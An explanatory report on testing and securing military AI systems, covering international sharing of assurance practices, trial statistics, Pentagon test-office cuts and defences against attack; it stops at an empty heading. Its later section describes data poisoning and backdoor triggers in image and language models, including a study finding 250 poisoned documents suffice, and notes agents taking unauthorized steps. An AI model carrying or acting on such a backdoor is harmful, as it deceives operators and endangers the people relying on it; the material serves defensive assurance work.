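# Sharing Cybersecurity and Reliability Practices for Military AI Between States

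## What is shared when states share assurance practices for military AI?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out objects in aerial video, plan supplies, steer uncrewed vehicles and advise commanders. Before they rely on such a system, they want reason to believe that it will work and that an opponent cannot easily make it fail. Engineers call the evidence and argument for that belief assurance. Producing it takes test ranges, large datasets, manuals and specialists. Governments already publish testing manuals, allies agree on common principles, and experts from the United States, China, India and Europe have drafted joint advice on testing. How much further states can go depends on what they would share and with whom.

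### The basic terms, and an imaginary drone

A military AI system is a weapon, sensor, decision aid or support tool whose function depends on a trained model. Developers train the model by giving it many examples, and a learning algorithm adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers are right. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), a computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of weights, which generally have no straightforward meaning. Engineers therefore cannot read a model like an ordinary program, and learn what it does mostly by testing it. Older military software that follows hand-written rules falls outside this definition and can be tested with standard software methods.

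Suppose an army flies a small reconnaissance drone with a camera. An onboard model processes each frame, draws a box around anything it classifies as an armoured vehicle, and sends the box to an operator, who decides what to do. The army trained the model on labelled photographs of tanks, troop carriers, lorries and tractors. In daylight trials over open ground, it detected 95% of armoured vehicles. The drone and its numbers are invented, but the task is real and can be harder. *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI* (Callahan, 2025) describes a system that has to watch a convoy of identical pickup trucks in a region where both civilians and irregular fighters drive them.

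Reliability is the probability that a system does its task correctly under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The drone's reliability is 95% per vehicle, a figure that is meaningful only for daylight and open ground. Those conditions are part of its operating envelope, the range of conditions in which testers have shown that it works. Robustness is how well a system performs when conditions or inputs differ from those it was built on. If the drone finds only 60 of 100 vehicles when there is snow on the ground, it is fairly reliable inside its envelope but not very robust. The Department of Defense sets a stricter standard for robustness (no unacceptably poor performance, whatever the input or mission) and warns that models tend to perform badly in the worst case unless developers train them specifically to avoid this.

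Cybersecurity protects a system and its data from people who try to read, alter or disable them. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) requires project teams to analyse conventional risks, such as data breaches, and also the ways an adversary could interfere with the AI model itself. An adversary might show the model a misleading input or corrupt the examples from which it learns, which is known as data poisoning.

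Assurance covers all of this. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines it as grounds for sufficient confidence that, throughout its life and within its defined scope, a system will achieve what its owners intend without unacceptable risk. Engineers set out those grounds in an assurance case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. This is not a guarantee, as the British defence laboratory Dstl points out in its introductory guide, *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), which adds that assessors who find no evidence against a system probably haven't looked hard enough.

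Much of the evidence comes from test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). In Dstl's usage, a test checks one function against a pass mark, such as whether a drone can find a parked tank from a kilometre away. An evaluation combines many tests and trial uses into an overall judgement. Verification compares the system with its specification, while validation compares it with what the user needs. The drone could pass verification and fail validation if the specification required only daylight detection but the brigade receiving it fights at night. These definitions are common but not universal. The *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* from NIST, the US civilian standards institute, was still an outline open for comment in 2025.

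### Failures nobody intends and failures an opponent causes

A drone can miss a tank because snow has changed the outline of the hull. This is a reliability failure, because nobody caused it deliberately. If the crew has covered the tank with something chosen to confuse the drone's model, the miss is a security failure, though it looks the same on the operator's screen.

Reliability, though, is an average over the conditions that happen to turn up, while security depends on the worst conditions somebody can bring about, so a flaw too rare to matter for reliability can be decisive for security. If the model cannot recognise a vehicle under one pattern of netting, and one vehicle in a thousand happens to carry it, the flaw lowers the detection rate in ordinary trials by about a tenth of a percentage point, and a sensible tester might leave it for later. An opponent who learns of the flaw can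 hang that netting on every vehicle he owns, and detection drops from 95 in 100 to almost none.

Official definitions often combine cybersecurity and reliability. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, defines "reliable" to include safety, security and effectiveness. Britain's reliability principle also requires systems to be secure, according to AI Knowledge Tree's *The UK's AI Principles*, one of a set of discussion cards made with Dstl. Combining the two makes sense within one ministry because separate reviews can miss dangers that involve both. Kapusta and colleagues describe a robot that passes two such reviews. The penetration testers look for familiar software vulnerabilities and the safety board checks the mechanical parts, but neither group asks whether a manipulated sensor input could make the robot move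 dangerously. When dealing with a rival state, however, a government may have reason to separate the two, because it may sincerely want the rival's drone to stop mistaking tractors for tanks but not want it to resist deception.

### A ladder of things to share

"Sharing" can mean anything from signing a statement of principle to handing over a working drone. It helps to order these possibilities from least to most revealing.

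| Rung | What the partner receives | For the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Commitments about developing and using AI | "We test every model before we field it" |
| Documented procedures | Manuals on who tests what, and when | The steps from first photographs to field trial |
| Test criteria | Rules for how much testing is enough, and pass marks | "Find at least 90 vehicles in 100 by daylight" |
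| Tools | Software and simulators for running tests | A program that adds fog or snow to images |
| Test data | The examples on which testers try the model | Labelled vehicle images the model has never met |
| Test results | Scores, and the conditions behind them | 95 in 100 on open ground, 60 in snow |
| Known vulnerabilities | Conditions or manipulations that cause failure | The netting |
| The system itself | Weights, code and hardware | A working drone |

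The order is approximate, because a precise pass mark can reveal more to an outsider than a generic simulator. Still, real documents fit the levels fairly well.

At the most basic level, states share the commitments in the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a non-binding text that the United States developed. States unveiled it in February 2023, and 32 had endorsed it by 1 November that year, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023). Endorsing states agree that military AI should have well-defined uses and be rigorously tested for those uses. They also promise to release "appropriate information" on how they carry this out, and each government decides what is appropriate.

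Procedures are the next level of sharing. The American manual and guidebook are public, as is the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers methods such as adversarial testing, where testers deliberately try to make the system fail. The UK Ministry of Defence published the first part of its directive with references to internal policy removed. The second part, a risk-assessment toolkit, was not publicly available in mid-2025, judging by AI Knowledge Tree's *JSP 936*. However, the UK's Defence AI Centre has published a practitioner's handbook to go with the policy, according to the law firm Burges Salmon.

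The best guide to sharing test criteria is a proposal by American, Indian, European and Chinese experts, who agreed on 22 practices after nearly two years of track 2 dialogue, meaning talks between people who do not speak for their governments. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the American think tank CNAS, summarises these practices. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV*, urges states to consider publishing, subject to national security, their documentation standards, the criteria that determine how rigorous testing must be, and the criteria for judging how severe a possible accident is. A rule such as "the worse the possible accident, the harder we test" is one such criterion, and publishing it reveals much less than publishing the pass mark for a particular drone.

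States closely guard test data and anything more sensitive, even at home. The US Department of Defense requires an independent test set that draws on existing scenarios, such as defence planning scenarios. Testers may not show it to the company that builds the model, because a model tuned to the test set would pass it. Information on known errors and weaknesses is among the most sensitive material. The UK Ministry of Defence requires this information to accompany every model meant for real use, so that the next user understands the risk. It also requires a model built from classified data to carry at least the same classification as the data.

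A practice is a way of working that another state could apply to its own systems. Procedures, criteria and tools are practices. Principles are too general to count, since a promise to test rigorously does not tell anyone how to do it. Results, vulnerabilities and the system itself are too specific, since they concern only one machine. Dstl makes a related distinction between process-based assurance, which rests on how developers built something, and product-based assurance, which rests on examining the finished item. Test data is harder to classify. The method for collecting and labelling vehicle images is a practice, but the images are an asset that a partner could use to train its own detector. Information about weaknesses divides in a similar way. Published research on how image models generally fail is useful to every tester, while a list of what defeats a particular drone is specific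 to that system.

### Who shares, and with whom

Close allies expect to fight side by side, so each needs some confidence in the other's systems. NATO members have committed to six principles of responsible use, including reliability, and can discuss how to apply them at the alliance's review board on data and AI. A looser partner might join exercises or buy equipment without being bound to fight on the same side. A rival's forces may one day face the sharing state's systems. Sharing with all states in practice means publishing, which reaches every rival, so a government should publish only what it would be content for any of them to read.

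Sharing with a rival is usually called a confidence-building measure, a normally voluntary step that reduces uncertainty between states without limiting their weapons. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea's popularity to the Cold War and gives crisis hotlines and invitations to watch military exercises as examples. The United Nations disarmament office (UNODA) uses the term more broadly. The repository in its *Military Confidence-Building Measures* includes limits on troops and weapons, as well as the exchange of information on ammunition safety and security, which is close to assurance. The United States also set a nuclear precedent when it shared weapon safeguards with other states. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that confidence-building measures cannot replace arms control treaties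 or other binding instruments.

Companies as well as governments can share assurance practices, and governments often lack what a partner would want because companies build many of the models. The Department of Defense cautions that its traditional data rights may not routinely give it access to a supplier's training and test data, which it would need before it could share them. The UK Ministry of Defence tells its teams to settle in the contract who owns the data, models and tests, and to check whether foreign export controls restrict them. Companies also have commercial reasons to advocate testing. Callahan, for example, works for Scale AI, which develops its own model evaluations.

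Military laboratories such as Dstl are closer to the state. They have access to classified work and often publish the general part of it. Academics have the most freedom to meet rivals but usually have the least to share. This is probably one reason Chinese and American experts could agree on 22 practices, nearly all of them about procedure.

### Where dependability and vulnerability overlap

Shoker and colleagues argue that parties can cooperate on making AI safe while keeping their work on performance to themselves, because the two are separate areas of research. For example, a chatbot that refuses to give out details of bomb-building has become safer without becoming more capable. The distinction works less well for a military drone. If its model stops confusing tractors with tanks, the same improvement makes farmers safer and gives the army a better weapon.

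The central difficulty is that the knowledge that makes a military AI system dependable overlaps with the knowledge needed to defeat it. Operators of a drone that looks for tanks must know where it fails before they can trust it, and an enemy hiding a tank would want the same information. Callahan recommends giving operators the results of red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, as a "user's guide" to a system's weaknesses, but the guide would also show those weaknesses to an enemy who obtained it. A state cannot count on sharing its test results without revealing vulnerabilities, because good tests expose them. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, observes that operational tests routinely reveal new vulnerabilities and failure modes. The overlap is far from total, however. An army can explain why it keeps a separate test set while telling a rival almost nothing about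 whether camouflage netting fools the drone. If it shares the drone's scores for each type of cover, the rival may learn which types to try first.

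## How is a military AI system shown to be reliable?

An engineer can test ordinary software by checking that it follows a written rule. If a fuel gauge should give a warning at 10%, the engineer tests it just above and just below that level and, if the warning doesn't appear when it should, can find the cause in the code. The reconnaissance drone has no written rule for recognising a tank, so testers have to judge its model by how it behaves.

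In 2021 a US commission on AI and national security concluded that "an entirely new type of T&E [test and evaluation] will be needed", according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges* (2023). The Pentagon has kept most of the familiar stages but changed the work done in them. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes much of that work for military machines that act without continuous human control. Most of its guidance also applies to the drone.

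### The task and the data

Testers begin by settling what the system must do and where. "Find armoured vehicles" is too vague to test, because nobody can tell whether a drone that misses a tank under a bridge has failed. A tester can check "Find at least 90 armoured vehicles in 100, by daylight, over open ground, from below 300 metres". The Department of Defense says that requirements for autonomous systems are often subjective, inconsistent or untestable. It recommends that developers draw storyboards of each task and go through them with the people who will operate the system.

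The operating envelope is harder to define than the task. It includes rain, haze, wind, the angle of the sun, terrain, civilian traffic and the enemy's actions. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions or trillions of combinations. Testers of ordinary software can often sort inputs into groups that the code handles in the same way, and try one from each group. They have no such groups for a trained model, which may work as well in rain as in clear weather but fail when the sun is low. Mistakes in defining the envelope can also stay hidden for months. For example, the developers may have taken "daylight" to mean noon without the brigade knowing.

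Testers next examine the data, which partly determine how the system behaves, as source code does in an ordinary program. To establish custody, they check who collected and labelled each image, who has altered it since, and whether anyone could have tampered with it. They also check the data's quality. Developers should divide the images into a training set, a validation set for adjusting the model's settings, and a test set kept out of training and adjustment. If neighbouring frames from one video end up in both the training and test sets, the model can score well through something close to memorisation.

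Military data are hard to label and collect. Labelling them takes people who can tell a troop carrier from a self-propelled gun. Pictures of enemy equipment in realistic use are scarce, and the Department of Defense points out that adversaries actively conceal and mislead. A system trained on bad data typically scores well in the laboratory and poorly elsewhere. The department gives the example of a vehicle that seems to recognise stop signs but is braking for a certain shade of red. Similarly, if all the tanks in the drone's data were photographed on a dusty training ground and all the tractors on green farmland, the drone may have learned to identify tanks by the dust.

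### From the model to the crew

Testers then run the model by itself on the test set and count its mistakes. Suppose the set contains 100 armoured vehicles and 900 tractors and lorries. The model puts a box around 95 of the armoured vehicles, so its recall (the share of real targets it finds) is 95%. It also boxes 45 of the civilian vehicles, so its precision (the share of its boxes that are right) is 95 out of 140, or 68%.

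If the same model flies over a district where only 10 vehicles in 1,000 are armoured and makes errors at the same rates, it will find nine or ten of them and wrongly box about 50 tractors. Precision falls to 16%, and the operator sees about five false boxes for every true one. A single accuracy score would hide this, so testers report several measures and the mix of cases behind them. They also test the model with blurred frames, failed sensors and deliberately manipulated inputs. When ordinary software fails a test, a programmer can usually find and fix the faulty line, but a model often needs more training, which may introduce errors in cases it used to get right.

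A drone can fail even when its AI model works well. The camera may vibrate, or the processor may lag so that the box drawn around a tank marks where the tank was two seconds earlier. The Department of Defense compares the model to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test separately and then again as part of the whole aircraft. One method for finding faults between components is systems-theoretic process analysis. Engineers map which person or part controls what, then ask what would happen if each command were missing, wrong, badly timed or too long.

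A team used this method before flight tests of an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, but the team found 50 more safety-critical issues, including unclear handovers between the human and the software. The findings led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. This is a single case, which the department presents to recommend the method, but 50 is a lot of issues to find after the official reviews.

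Testers next assess the crew. Usability tests of ordinary software mostly check whether people can work the controls, but testers of the drone also need to know whether operators trust the boxes to the right degree. An operator may approve every box after a morning of correct ones, or ignore a box because the previous five were false. The Department of Defense regards questionnaires as inadequate for this and recommends measuring response times, accuracy and awareness of the situation, including when operators are tired or under stress. The choice of measures depends on the operator's job. Someone who approves each decision needs a clear display, while someone who supervises from a distance needs a warning early enough to act on. The department concedes that its measures for teams of people and machines are not yet mature.

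### Simulators and field trials

Testers cannot fly a drone through a billion combinations of conditions, so they simulate most of them. Software can vary the light, terrain and sensor noise at random and produce far more scenes than a person could write. Other tools search for conditions where a small change causes a large change in performance, and testers can then examine those conditions in expensive live trials.

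The simulator needs testing too. The Pentagon requires testers to validate a simulation and accredit it for a specific use, because one that is good enough for checking a drone's route may render snow too crudely for other uses. Testers run comparable situations in the simulator and in the field, and compare the spread of the results as well as the average. A simulator with the right average but too narrow a spread will understate how often the drone performs very badly. Some decision software also runs properly only in real time, so it behaves less realistically when testers speed up the simulation.

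An autonomous dogfighting program from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, easily beat a human pilot in a digital simulation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*. The win was good evidence of how the program performed with simulated aircraft, but its relevance to real aircraft depended on how closely the simulation matched them, which only flying could show. The Department of Defense therefore treats simulation as a complement to live testing and warns against relying on it too much.

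In field trials, real crews fly the drone over real vehicles, at dusk and along tree lines as well as on open ground. These trials give the most direct evidence, but there are never many because each one takes airspace, vehicles and people's time. Repeating a test on an ordinary program usually adds little evidence, because the same input gives the same answer. For the drone, the evidence comes from repeated trials in varied conditions, so someone has to decide how many to fund.

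### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the army wants to show that the drone finds at least a fraction R of armoured vehicles, where R is 99%. If the trials are independent, a drone that finds exactly that fraction has a probability of R^n of completing n trials without a miss. For ten trials, that is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Ten trials without a miss are therefore weak evidence for the claim, because a drone slightly worse than 99% would usually achieve the same result.

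The army needs a run so long that an inadequate drone would seldom survive it. If it wants confidence C, it must choose n so that R^n is no larger than 1−C. Taking logarithms, and turning the inequality round because ln(R) is negative, gives:

n ≥ ln(1−C) / ln(R)

With C = 0.95 and R = 0.99, the answer is 298.07, so the drone must pass 299 trials without a failure.

| Reliability to be shown | Trials without a failure, at 95% confidence |
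|---|---|
| 0.90 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |
| 0.9999 | 29,956 |

Each additional nine of reliability takes about ten times as many trials to demonstrate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) sets out the safety integrity levels that engineers use for safety-critical functions. Level 2 starts at 99%, level 3 at 99.9% and level 4 at 99.99%. Nearly 3,000 trials without a failure would only just show that a system meets the minimum for level 3.

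The 95% means that a drone less than 99% reliable would pass this test at most one time in 20. The probability that a drone which has passed is at least 99% reliable may be higher or lower than 95%, because it also depends on how reliable such drones usually are.

Good systems can also fail the test. A drone that is 99.9% reliable has about a one in four chance of missing at least once in 299 trials. Testers can allow for one miss, but then they need 473 trials to support the same claim. The imaginary drone found 95 vehicles in 100, which just fails to establish a true rate above 90% at 95% confidence, because a drone with a true rate of only 90% would still score 95 or better in about 6% of such tests.

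This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent and that they resemble the conditions of use. The first assumption fails if testers film one parked tank and count the 299 frames as separate trials. Whatever causes an error in one frame will probably cause an error in the next, so the footage is much closer to a single trial.

The second assumption takes more trials to satisfy. If ten conditions matter and each can take three values, such as clear, hazy or foggy, there are 59,049 combinations. Testing each one 299 times would take more than 17 million trials, which no army will run. Testers instead vary many conditions at once, according to a statistical design, and estimate how much each affects the result. This approach needs far fewer trials, but it works well only if performance changes fairly smoothly from one condition to the next, and with trained models it doesn't always.

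### New conditions and new versions

The drone found 95% of vehicles on open ground and 60% in snow. If one trial in ten took place in snow, its overall score would be 91.5%. In a theatre where snow covers the ground on seven days in ten, the same drone would find about 70%. Both figures are correct for their mix of conditions, but a buyer who had only the first would overestimate how well the drone would perform in that theatre.

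Soldiers also use equipment in ways nobody planned. The Department of Defense cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for static targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Those crews could see when a new technique was going wrong and correct it. An autonomous system may have nobody to do this, so testers have to find out beforehand whether it can cope. The department's other examples are a surveillance aircraft that relies on satellite navigation but flies into a conflict where the signal is unavailable, and a ground vehicle moved from marked American roads to Britain, where traffic drives on the left.

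Testing continues after the system enters service because some grave failures are too rare for any affordable trial to reveal. The Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need data logging, user reports and further exercises in the field. Monitoring a model is harder than monitoring a program that crashes and leaves an error message. If a drone misses a tank, its records show an empty field, so somebody needs another source of information to discover the miss, such as a second sensor or later photographs from another aircraft. A change in how often operators reject the boxes the drone draws around suspected tanks is an easier warning sign to track, but it doesn't help detect tanks the drone never marked.

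Test results can also stop applying when the model is updated, even if the conditions of use stay the same. Retraining can alter weights throughout the model, so 299 clean trials of the old version are, strictly speaking, evidence about a different system. Suppose the old version missed five vehicles in 100 and the new one misses three. The new version is better on average, but if those three are troop carriers that the old version always found, crews used to the old version will trust the new one to find them. Testers therefore need to compare the two versions case by case.

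Rerunning stored images through a new model is quick, but repeating the field trials at ten a day takes a month for 299 trials and most of a year for 2,995. How much of the old evidence still applies after a change is a matter of judgement. Nearly all of it may remain valid after an update to the map display, but if the detector is retrained, little remains valid beyond the tests of the airframe and radio.

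Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomy in US weapons, requires testers to confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. After a change, testers must also check that critical safety features have not degraded, using automated tools wherever feasible. The operational testing office can require separate tests for each new operating state (a mode in which the weapon can behave differently), and some changes may require retesting the whole weapon.

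A few systems update themselves while in use, so their test results describe only the version that was tested. The Department of Defense warns that such a system can drift away from the required performance, or lose nearly all of its original training as it adapts to recent experience. Months of quiet patrols, for example, might leave it unable to handle a rare emergency.

### Language models and agents

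The drone has a narrow job, but a staff officer can type anything into a language model, from a question about spare parts to a request for a plan of attack, and nobody can list the conditions in advance. Testers have to sample many questions, because three hundred good answers about spare parts would be strong evidence of reliability on that subject but almost none of reliability on attack plans. They also have to repeat each question, because these models usually choose their words partly at random and may give different answers to the same question.

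Plans are also harder to score than image recognition, because competent officers can disagree about a plan but not about whether a picture contains a tank. Callahan imagines a model recommending a strike on a command post inside a building. A good test, he argues, would check whether the model also offers a smaller munition or a different angle of attack that would spare a nearby school, and whether it advises against the strike when the expected civilian harm is excessive. The people who write the test have to decide what counts as excessive, so the score partly measures whether the model agrees with them.

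Even so, such tests can find things a general exam would miss. Scale AI (Callahan's employer) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies gave prominent language models national security scenarios written by experts. The models were more likely to recommend escalation when advising the United States or Britain than when advising China, Russia or India. An officer using one of these models for a war game might never notice this bias.

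Khlaaf and Myers West object to using general benchmarks for military purposes. They point out that aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design against requirements for that kind of aircraft, and that no certificate exists for vehicles in general. Likewise, a model's score on puzzles cannot show that it is fit to select targets. They are also sceptical of red-teaming as AI companies practise it, because probing a model for harmful answers without a specific use in mind does not show whether it meets any particular safety requirement. Callahan is much more hopeful about benchmarks and red teams, but he agrees that off-the-shelf models are not good enough for the battlefield and that tests must match the mission.

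Agents are models that use software tools to carry out a series of actions, and longer tasks give them more chances to make mistakes. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, it will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 82% of the time. To reach 99% for the whole task, it would need about 99.95% per step. Real agents sometimes notice and correct their own errors, and sometimes build on them. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks as well as single steps. They also have to check what the agent did along the way, since it can reach the right result after taking an unauthorized action.

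The most promising approach is probably to limit what the system does. A language model that only summarises maintenance records from a fixed set of forms has something like an operating envelope, which a general-purpose model lacks. An agent that can read the supply database but cannot place orders has fewer ways to make expensive mistakes. These limits give up much of the flexibility that made the model attractive, which may be why the approach is unpopular.

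### Speed and oversight in the United States

Josh Wallin's study for CNAS, *Safe and Effective* (2025), examines how the Pentagon builds and tests military AI systems. Wallin found that problems arise well before a system reaches the test range. Users and testers may not know that a product contains AI, so he recommends that contracts require companies to disclose which parts use it. He would select systems for extra scrutiny based on the features that make them hard to assure, because broad definitions of AI also cover old, well-understood software. He also wants operators to work with developers early, when changes are cheap. Operators should have the system's behaviour explained to them, he argues, because a model may learn an effective tactic that no operator will accept.

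Wallin advises turning principles such as "equitability" into quantities that a tester can measure, and continuing to revise those measures with developers and operators, because a model's technical score may not reflect its performance on a mission. He also recommends common, validated simulators so that each programme doesn't have to build its own. He thinks test safety rules should account for the fact that an uncrewed aircraft endangers fewer people when it crashes. Several of these proposals would save time without reducing the evidence, which matters because many in the American debate treat speed and testing as opposites.

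In late May 2025, two months after the study, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts at DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Its staff was to fall from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive, and most of its 100 to 200 contractors were to go, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025). Hegseth said that the office did redundant work that slowed weapons delivery and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025). The armed services still conduct tests, but a smaller office oversees them. Former officials said the quality of the office's second opinions might suffer but safety might not, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight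 office* (2025).

A year later, *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Remaining staff had more programmes than they could handle, sometimes in fields they did not know. They told the auditors that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. The findings concern the office's capacity to oversee all weapons, not only AI, and GAO did not report that any particular weapon had failed because of the cuts.

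The Pentagon's AI strategy takes a similar approach. The Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued the strategy in a memorandum on 9 January. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles in contracting, hiring and data sharing. He wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for procurement. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement that is not in statute. Read literally, that could include the retesting rules in Directive 3000.09, which are department policy. The memorandum orders measurements of deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but its public text sets no figure for reliability.

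There are serious arguments for fielding military AI quickly. Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." Commercial models improve quickly, so a slow approval process may leave soldiers with a well-tested model that performs worse than its untested successor. Opponents also adapt, so evidence about last year's battlefield becomes less useful. Hegseth also wants continuous experiments with operators and feedback within days, which could expose a system to more real conditions than any test range could. However, his memorandum doesn't estimate either risk, so readers can't check the comparison.

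Khlaaf and Myers West, both at the AI Now Institute, argue that this kind of reasoning lowers the safety standard without anyone openly deciding to lower it. They start from the work of Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. In his scheme, engineers calculate the risk of a technology and public institutions decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that no comparable public decision exists for AI, so companies have set their own standards. A safety case used to be an argument that a system meets a given threshold in a given use, but some AI companies now apply the term to general claims about what a model can or will do. The race with China is then used to justify the weaker standard, and the United States may end up with systems that an enemy can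 exploit.

Khlaaf and Myers West's account of the vocabulary is persuasive, and it explains how a system can pass a "safety" evaluation that has little to do with its military use. Their claim that military thresholds have fallen is harder to establish. They argue mainly from concepts and policy, and do not compare failure rates or pass marks for similar systems over time. They also reject human performance as a yardstick, arguing that models fail in different and less predictable ways. That is a good reason not to use it alone, but a commander choosing between a model and an exhausted analyst will surely want to know how often the analyst is wrong.

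Their paper appeared in April 2025, before the staff cuts and the new strategy. Both fit its warning about weaker checks, though neither shows how often the resulting systems fail. Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, made a more practical objection that spring, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. He said that if fear of losing to China drives systems into the field too fast, soldiers will discover in battle that the systems don't work as intended.

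Jin and Kapusta (2025) take an intermediate position, with an assurance framework designed to let the Pentagon field systems quickly without overlooking critical risks. Hegseth's field experiments could help, since every sortie is a potential trial and a busy unit might fly 299 in a few weeks. But the sorties count as evidence only if someone records the conditions, finds out what the drone missed and reports the failures even when the schedule is tight. Independent testers usually do that work, and the Pentagon now has fewer of them centrally.

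## How is a military AI system protected against attack?

Field trials reveal much more about how the reconnaissance drone copes with snow, haze and tired operators than about how it copes with an opponent. An opponent can tamper with the model's training photographs before the first trial, and can keep attacking for as long as the drone is in service. Engineers therefore defend a military AI system at every stage of its life, but the defences are much better at some stages than at others.

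*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out NIST's vocabulary for these attacks. It separates predictive AI, such as the drone's detector, from generative AI, such as a language model. It sorts attacks on each by the stage of the system's life at which they occur, the attacker's aim, and what the attacker controls and knows. An attacker may want to make the system unusable, make it give wrong answers, or extract secrets from it. With generative AI, an attacker may also want to get round the owner's restrictions and misuse the system. The attacker's knowledge of the inside of the model ranges from almost nothing in a "black-box" attack to everything, including the weights, in a "white-box" attack.

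### Poisoned data

An attacker who corrupts the training data can make the whole model perform badly, but standard measures such as recall and precision will usually show the damage before the army fields the drone. A backdoor is much harder to notice. The model learns to give a wrong answer when a trigger, such as a painted symbol, is present, and otherwise works normally. Researchers have used sunglasses and earrings as triggers in facial recognition systems. A drone with a backdoor could find 95 tanks in 100 in every trial and then miss every tank that carries the symbol. Running 2,995 trials instead of ten would not help testers find the backdoor unless they happened to paint that symbol on a tank.

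Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker had to corrupt a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model means an impractical number of documents. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. The larger models generally received more text, as they would in practice. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase.

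The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250, whatever the size of the model. For the largest model, those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required the same share as in the smallest model, the attacker would have had to plant about 5,400 documents. The pattern also held when the team gave finished models further training on a narrower task, which is how an army would usually adapt a commercial model. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

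But gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a subtler one would take more documents. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, and they found that more training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. The figure of 250 also doesn't apply to the drone, whose model learns from labelled images. Still, an army can no longer assume that a huge dataset will dilute a small amount of poisoned data.

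The main defence is data provenance, which means keeping the records that testers need for their custody checks. Teams can add a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if anyone alters it. Keeping these records takes staff time, and strictly requiring them means discarding useful pictures whose origin nobody can establish. The records also don't protect against a dishonest labeller, because false labels can come with correct paperwork.

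Engineers can also filter out training examples that look different from the rest. According to Vassilev and colleagues, filters work best when the attacker has corrupted a fairly large part of the data, but Souly's results suggest that attackers often don't need to corrupt that much. Another method is to train several models on separate parts of the data and let them vote, so that a few poisoned examples can corrupt only a few of the votes. The army then has to build and run several models, each trained on less data.

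Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over training. The cases they list involved Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from material that outsiders sent them. Armies should probably worry most about models they retrain on images from the front, since the enemy controls part of what those images show.

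### Compromised suppliers

Most armies will buy a large model and adapt it rather than train one from scratch. Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors in a supplied model survived both the buyer's fine-tuning and additional safety training. Ordinary software components can also carry malicious code, and a company that trains a model for a customer could alter the model's structure.

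Armies can require suppliers to attach a cryptographic signature to each component file, and set drones to load only files with a valid signature. This costs little to run, but someone has to keep an inventory of every component and protect the signing keys. A valid signature proves that nobody has changed the file since the supplier signed it, but checking signatures doesn't detect a backdoor that an attacker planted before then.

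The buyer can also inspect the model. Some tools try to reconstruct the trigger from the model's behaviour, but they generally assume the trigger is a fixed pattern in a fixed place. Others use a second model trained to recognise backdoored ones, which may require training thousands of models for comparison. Khaddaj and colleagues, cited by NIST, showed that without further assumptions about the attack, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature of the data. For example, a drone that has learned to ignore tanks with a certain symbol has learned a pattern in its training photographs, much as it might have learned to look for dust.

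Vassilev and colleagues call protection against poisoned models from suppliers "a critical open problem". They suggest, among other measures, treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage it can do. If the drone's detector can draw boxes but has no access to the flight controls or the radio, a backdoor can make it miss a tank but cannot send the drone to the enemy. This limit rules out any design in which the model does more.

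### Stolen weights

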